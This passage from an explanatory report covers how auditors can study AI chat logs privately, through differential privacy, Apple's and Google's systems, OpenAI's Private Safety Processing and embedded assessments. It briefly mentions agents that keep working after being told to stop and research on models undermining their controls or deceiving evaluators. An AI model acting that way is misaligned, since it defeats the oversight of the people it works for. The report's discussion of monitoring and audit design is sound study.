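p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 73%. A "yes" is then p/(1 − p) = e^ε times as likely from somebody whose true answer is yes as from somebody whose true answer is no, which is exactly what the definition allows.

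If the company receives Y answers of "yes", it can correct for the false ones and estimate the true number as

(Y − n(1 − p))/(2p − 1).

The standard deviation of this estimate is √n · e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1), or about 0.96√n at ε = 1. Under central DP, the company would collect the true answers and add Laplace noise once, with a standard deviation of 1.4 for any n. The table is based on the assumption that the true answer is yes for 0.15% of users, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

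| Phones asked | True number of "yes" | Usual error, local DP | Usual error, central DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | ±190 | ±3 |
| 1 million | 1,500 | ±1,900 | ±3 |
| 800 million | 1.2 million | ±53,000 | ±3 |

With a million phones, the company could not tell the true figure from zero. With 800 million it would get a good estimate, but it still could not detect a behaviour found in one user per million, because 800 cases are far fewer than the error of 53,000. Theorists have proved that no local method can avoid an error that grows with the square root of the number of users.

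Raising ε to 4 reduces the error for a million phones to about ±270. This probably explains why companies that collect data under local DP have so often chosen large values of ε that critics call meaningless.

Some methods fall between central and local DP. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which each device adds a very small amount of noise and cryptography lets the company see only the total. If a million phones each add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0054, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 5.4. Central DP with Gaussian noise needs the same amount at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, while local DP at ε = 1 would give a standard deviation of about 960. But these systems require either close coordination between devices or servers run by several organisations that don't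 collude. An attacker who controls many fake devices can also weaken some of them.

### Apple's questions to phones

Apple uses local DP to learn what people do with its AI features. In April 2025 it described how this works for Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a written description. Apple asks randomly chosen phones whether their owners have used a particular phrase. Each phone sends either the true answer or a random one that names another phrase or none. Apple adds enough randomness that it can discover a phrase only if hundreds of people have used it. Only people who have agreed to share analytics take part.

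For longer text, such as email, Apple has a model write many artificial messages and converts them to embeddings. Each participating phone compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest artificial message, again with noise. Apple learns which artificial messages are most often closest and can use them to test or improve its models. The method resembles private evolution, except that the phones do the matching and no private email leaves them.

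Apple's method suits its aim of learning what is popular, but it would suit a safety auditor much less. Central DP can reveal a new category once about 14 people have used it, at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, while Apple's method needs hundreds of people. Apple also has to think of a phrase or write a similar message before any phone can report a match, so phones might never report a harm that nobody foresaw.

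More fundamentally, local DP can't protect a conversation with a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, because the model needs the user's actual words to reply. Adding noise on the phone can still protect the user's answers to a survey about the conversation.

### Encrypted uploads and approved code

Google has tried to get the accuracy of central DP without giving its own staff readable data. Its system, Provably Private Insights, depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware that can process data without letting the operator read it and can prove which code ran. Google uses the system for Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues presented it to other engineers in June 2026 in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*.

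Suppose a woman records her sister's appointment with a doctor, and her phone takes part in a study of how people use the Recorder app. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The phone checks a proof that the service is running code listed in a public log, then encrypts the transcript and uploads it with an access policy attached.

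The policy specifies which programs may process the transcript, the ε and δ they must use, and how many times they may process it. The policy must also appear in the public log, or the phone will not upload anything, so Google cannot secretly give one person a weaker policy than everyone else.

Google's ordinary servers store and forward the encrypted transcript but cannot decrypt it. The key service gives the decryption key only to a program that runs in a TEE and matches the policy. Inside the TEE, a small version of Google's open model Gemma assigns the transcript a topic, such as medical appointments. The program gives the model one upload at a time and clears its memory before the next.

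A second step limits how much each upload can add to the totals, counts the labels and adds noise. If nobody listed the topics in advance, it also removes rare topics. The key service keeps a record of which uploads the programs have already used, and a program must update that record before Google can decrypt the result. The record is stored with the keys, so restarting the service to erase the record would also destroy the keys to the uploads. Secured hardware can therefore enforce a privacy budget on the company that owns the data.

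The privacy guarantee holds whatever Gemma outputs, just as Urania's holds whatever keywords its model picks. Even if a prompt singled out this woman's transcript, her upload could change the totals by no more than the permitted amount.

If the limit on what each upload can contribute is too low, the totals leave out real activity, and if it is too high, the noise is larger than necessary. Analysts cannot look at the data to choose the limit, so the system uses a random subset of the uploads to estimate the 83rd percentile of what one upload contributes, then counts only the remaining uploads. No upload goes through both steps, so by parallel composition the total ε does not grow.

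The estimate has to be differentially private too, as an attack described by Cheu and colleagues shows. Alice's upload belongs either to one group, "normal", or to two, "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that belong to one group and 17 that belong to two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by how many groups they belong to, the 83rd number is always Alice's. That number sets the amount of noise added to the published totals. Even an attacker who never sees the number can measure the noise by subtracting the fake uploads from the totals.

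### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Google has published the source code, so anyone can compile it, check that the result matches the programs in the public log, and read the policy that applies to an upload. An outsider can therefore confirm, without Google's help, that only approved programs could open the data and that they added the stated noise.

The policy does not include the question put to Gemma or the exact limits on each upload, because the privacy proof does not depend on them. So an auditor can verify that a published count is private, but not that it is correct. A company could ask a slanted question, or use a model that mislabels most of the transcripts, and the proof would still hold. Outsiders also cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time.

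Fake uploads cause a similar problem. Differential privacy protects Alice even when the other 99 uploads are fake, but the fake ones still distort the count. Google also plans to offer a minimum group size as an option. Fake uploads would weaken that protection more, because an attacker could fill a group with invented devices. Cheu and colleagues recommend the option only to people who already trust whoever runs the system.

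Other information can leak despite the encryption. The length of an encrypted file suggests how long the recording was, and a program's timing or pattern of memory use may reveal something about its contents. The system does not yet prevent these leaks.

It also assumes that the chip maker is independent of Google and does not collude with it. In October 2025, researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent TEEs made by Intel and AMD, the two manufacturers whose technology Google names. The chip makers consider physical attacks outside the scope of what these products protect against. But the system is supposed to keep out the operator, who has physical access to the servers. For now the guarantee seems strong against a curious employee or an outside hacker, but weaker against a company determined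 to cheat.

Finally, ε covers only one upload, so if the woman's phone uploads something every day for a month, her total ε could be 30 times as large. Google plans to let policies protect a user's whole week instead, by grouping uploads inside the TEE under an identifier that its ordinary servers cannot read. The current system runs on ordinary processors and uses a model with only four billion parameters, so Google also plans to add graphics processors. A larger model could presumably judge a long chatbot conversation more reliably.

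### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Some businesses use OpenAI's models under zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps neither the prompts nor the replies after processing a request. As a result, its safety systems could only judge each exchange separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related exchanges.

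The page gives examples of behavior that only a longer record can reveal. Someone may repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate several accounts, or disguise a threat as routine research. An agent may keep working after its user tells it to stop.

The conversations stay on the customer's servers. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems scan the conversations and send OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity. OpenAI's staff cannot see the text, even when the system flags it. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation, for example to appeal. OpenAI still keeps and reviews images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

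Private Safety Processing protects privacy by reducing what staff see to two fields. It is not differential privacy. Each alert concerns one customer and must contain no noise, because a company cannot act on a single case at a small ε.

That also removes most of what an outside auditor would need. An auditor with access to everything OpenAI holds could count alerts by category but could not read the conversations behind them to tell how many were false alarms. The auditor also could not sample unflagged conversations to estimate how many harmful ones the system missed. An investigation like METR's, which depended on reading what agents had written, would need each customer's cooperation. A customer that was misusing the model would have a strong reason to refuse, and it would control the only copy of the conversations.

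An auditor could still test the system by opening an account, simulating misuse, such as splitting a dangerous request across ten sessions, and checking which alerts OpenAI receives. This would measure how well the system catches tricks the auditor can think of.

Companies have disagreed about how much text they need to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic later said it would let them keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the companies differ over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave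 the case with the customer. Gogia considers OpenAI's design workable but hard to verify, and says it is not a forensic record.

The August preview gave no technical detail. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the preview's central claim. It also noted that zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, so the scheme excludes the chats of most people who might come to harm.

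In November, OpenAI went further and began testing Private Inference, which keeps a business's prompts and the model's replies encrypted in isolated hardware while the model runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Together, the two products would leave OpenAI with very little customer text at any stage. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Incidents may be the hardest, because an investigation begins after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to decide which records to keep.

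### Letting approved people see more

Controlled access means letting approved reviewers study unpublished data under contract or on secured machines. The reviewers can see far more than a differentially private release with a small ε would reveal, so users depend on the reviewers' honesty and on the rules they work under. There are four common arrangements, and all have been tried.

In a secure room, reviewers can read the original records but cannot take them away. During copyright lawsuits in 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of a group of authors inspect its training data on an offline computer in its San Francisco office. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside. For the New York Times and other publishers, the company set up virtual machines (computers simulated on its own servers). That November, OpenAI's engineers erased search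 results that the publishers' experts had saved on one of them. The company recovered much of the data but not the file names and folders, and the publishers said they had to redo a week of work. The publishers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change they had requested. Either way, reviewers who work on a developer's machines can lose evidence through the developer's mistakes.

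AI companies have started to invite safety assessors to work inside the company on similar terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that giving independent assessors employee-like access inside the company can be deeper and more secure than sending material out. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

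Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The pilots concern models more than users, so they may offer little guidance on handling private chats.

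Under the second arrangement, reviewers never see the records. They write a query, and the developer runs it on its own machines and returns the answer, as Anthropic did for three research groups in its 2026 pilot. The non-profit OpenMined makes software for this, which lets a researcher write code using invented data in the same format as the real data. The data's owner reads the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real records and releases the result.

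Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner described two trials of OpenMined's software in 2025. In one, outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion as part of the Christchurch Call, an effort against online extremism that New Zealand and France started. In the other, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried out a way to test a model inside a TEE without showing the institute the model's parameters or the developer the test questions. The model was openly available, so the trial showed that the method works but did not audit a commercial system.

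Remote queries limit a researcher's independence because the data owner has to approve each one and knows what the researcher is looking for. When academics studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, Meta's staff ran the analyses on user data. Michael Wagner, the project's official observer, judged the results trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for later work.

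The third arrangement is to hand over a copy under contract, as courts have done with ChatGPT logs. This gives reviewers the most freedom, but a contract can only provide penalties for a leak, not prevent it. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began this way, when a psychologist collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app and passed it to the consultancy against Facebook's rules. In 2015 Facebook demanded that both delete the data and accepted their written assurances that they had. Three years later, journalists reported that copies still existed.

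Finally, users can donate their own logs, which doesn't require the developer's permission. In 2026 Jared Moore and colleagues analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of them members of a support group. The researchers could follow how a user's delusions and the chatbot's replies developed together over months, which no differentially private release could show. But people who volunteer after being harmed are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common such harm is. Donated logs also lack the developer's internal records, such as which safety checks raised a warning and whether anybody responded. The people a donor writes about have not agreed to have their information shared.

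| Access | What reviewers can see | Speed | Independence | Harm if someone leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room or on-site work | Original records, sometimes staff and models too | Weeks to set up, then fairly quick | Developer controls the scope and the machines | What a reviewer remembers or smuggles out |
| Queries on the developer's machines | Approved answers | Depends on each approval | Developer approves every question | Only the answers |
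| Copies under contract | Original records | Slow negotiation, then quick | High after delivery | Everything in the copy |
| Donated logs | Whole conversations, no internal records | Slow to recruit donors | High | The donors' chats and what they say about others |

For investigating a single death that followed a chatbot conversation, a secure room or the family's copy of the chat is probably best. Remote queries would frustrate the investigator, who would need a new approval after every answer. For comparing two model versions across millions of users, remote queries expose far fewer people than a secure room would and are probably just as informative.

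### Reading inside and adding noise on the way out

An auditor can read conversations in a secure room and publish only differentially private results. Suppose a classifier has flagged a large number of chats as showing suicidal intent, and the auditor reads a random sample of 1,000, each from a different user. If 300 are real cases, about 30% of the classifier's flags are correct. Sampling error makes that figure uncertain by about three percentage points, and Laplace noise at ε = 1 adds an error of only 0.3 points. The published correction to the company's statistics is therefore almost as accurate as it would be without noise, and only the auditor has read the 1,000 chats.

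The combination can still reveal what was in a chat. If the auditor finds an unfamiliar drug in one of those chats and then publishes a noisy count of users who mentioned it, the noise protects the count but not the drug's name. Categories taken from Anthropic's clusters have the same problem.

The auditor can avoid this by fixing the list of counts before reading anything, or by using partition selection to decide which new categories may appear. Neither method protects the written findings. If the auditor reports that a safeguard failed because users could switch languages halfway through, that sentence may depend on a single conversation. An editor has to check it for details that could identify someone, and the user's protection then depends on the editor's judgement rather than on ε.

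In a data clean room, analysts can run code on sensitive records, but the software releases only summaries. OpenAI's economists and their academic co-authors used one for a 2025 study that matched ChatGPT users with information about their jobs, and they received results only for groups of at least 100 people. An exact cutoff like this gives no formal privacy guarantee. A trusted execution environment (TEE) like Google's could add noise to each result and track the privacy budget, so neither the auditor nor the developer could skip either step.

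A trusted execution environment (TEE) would not stop a developer from leaving out the worst conversations before the audit, since the hardware proves which code ran but not that the developer supplied every record. To reduce suspicion of this, the developer could give a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs as it stores them. The fingerprint is a short number that reveals practically nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone later removed or altered a conversation. The developer would need a way to account for chats that users lawfully deleted, perhaps by keeping a separate fingerprint for each chat. It also could not fingerprint conversations it never kept.
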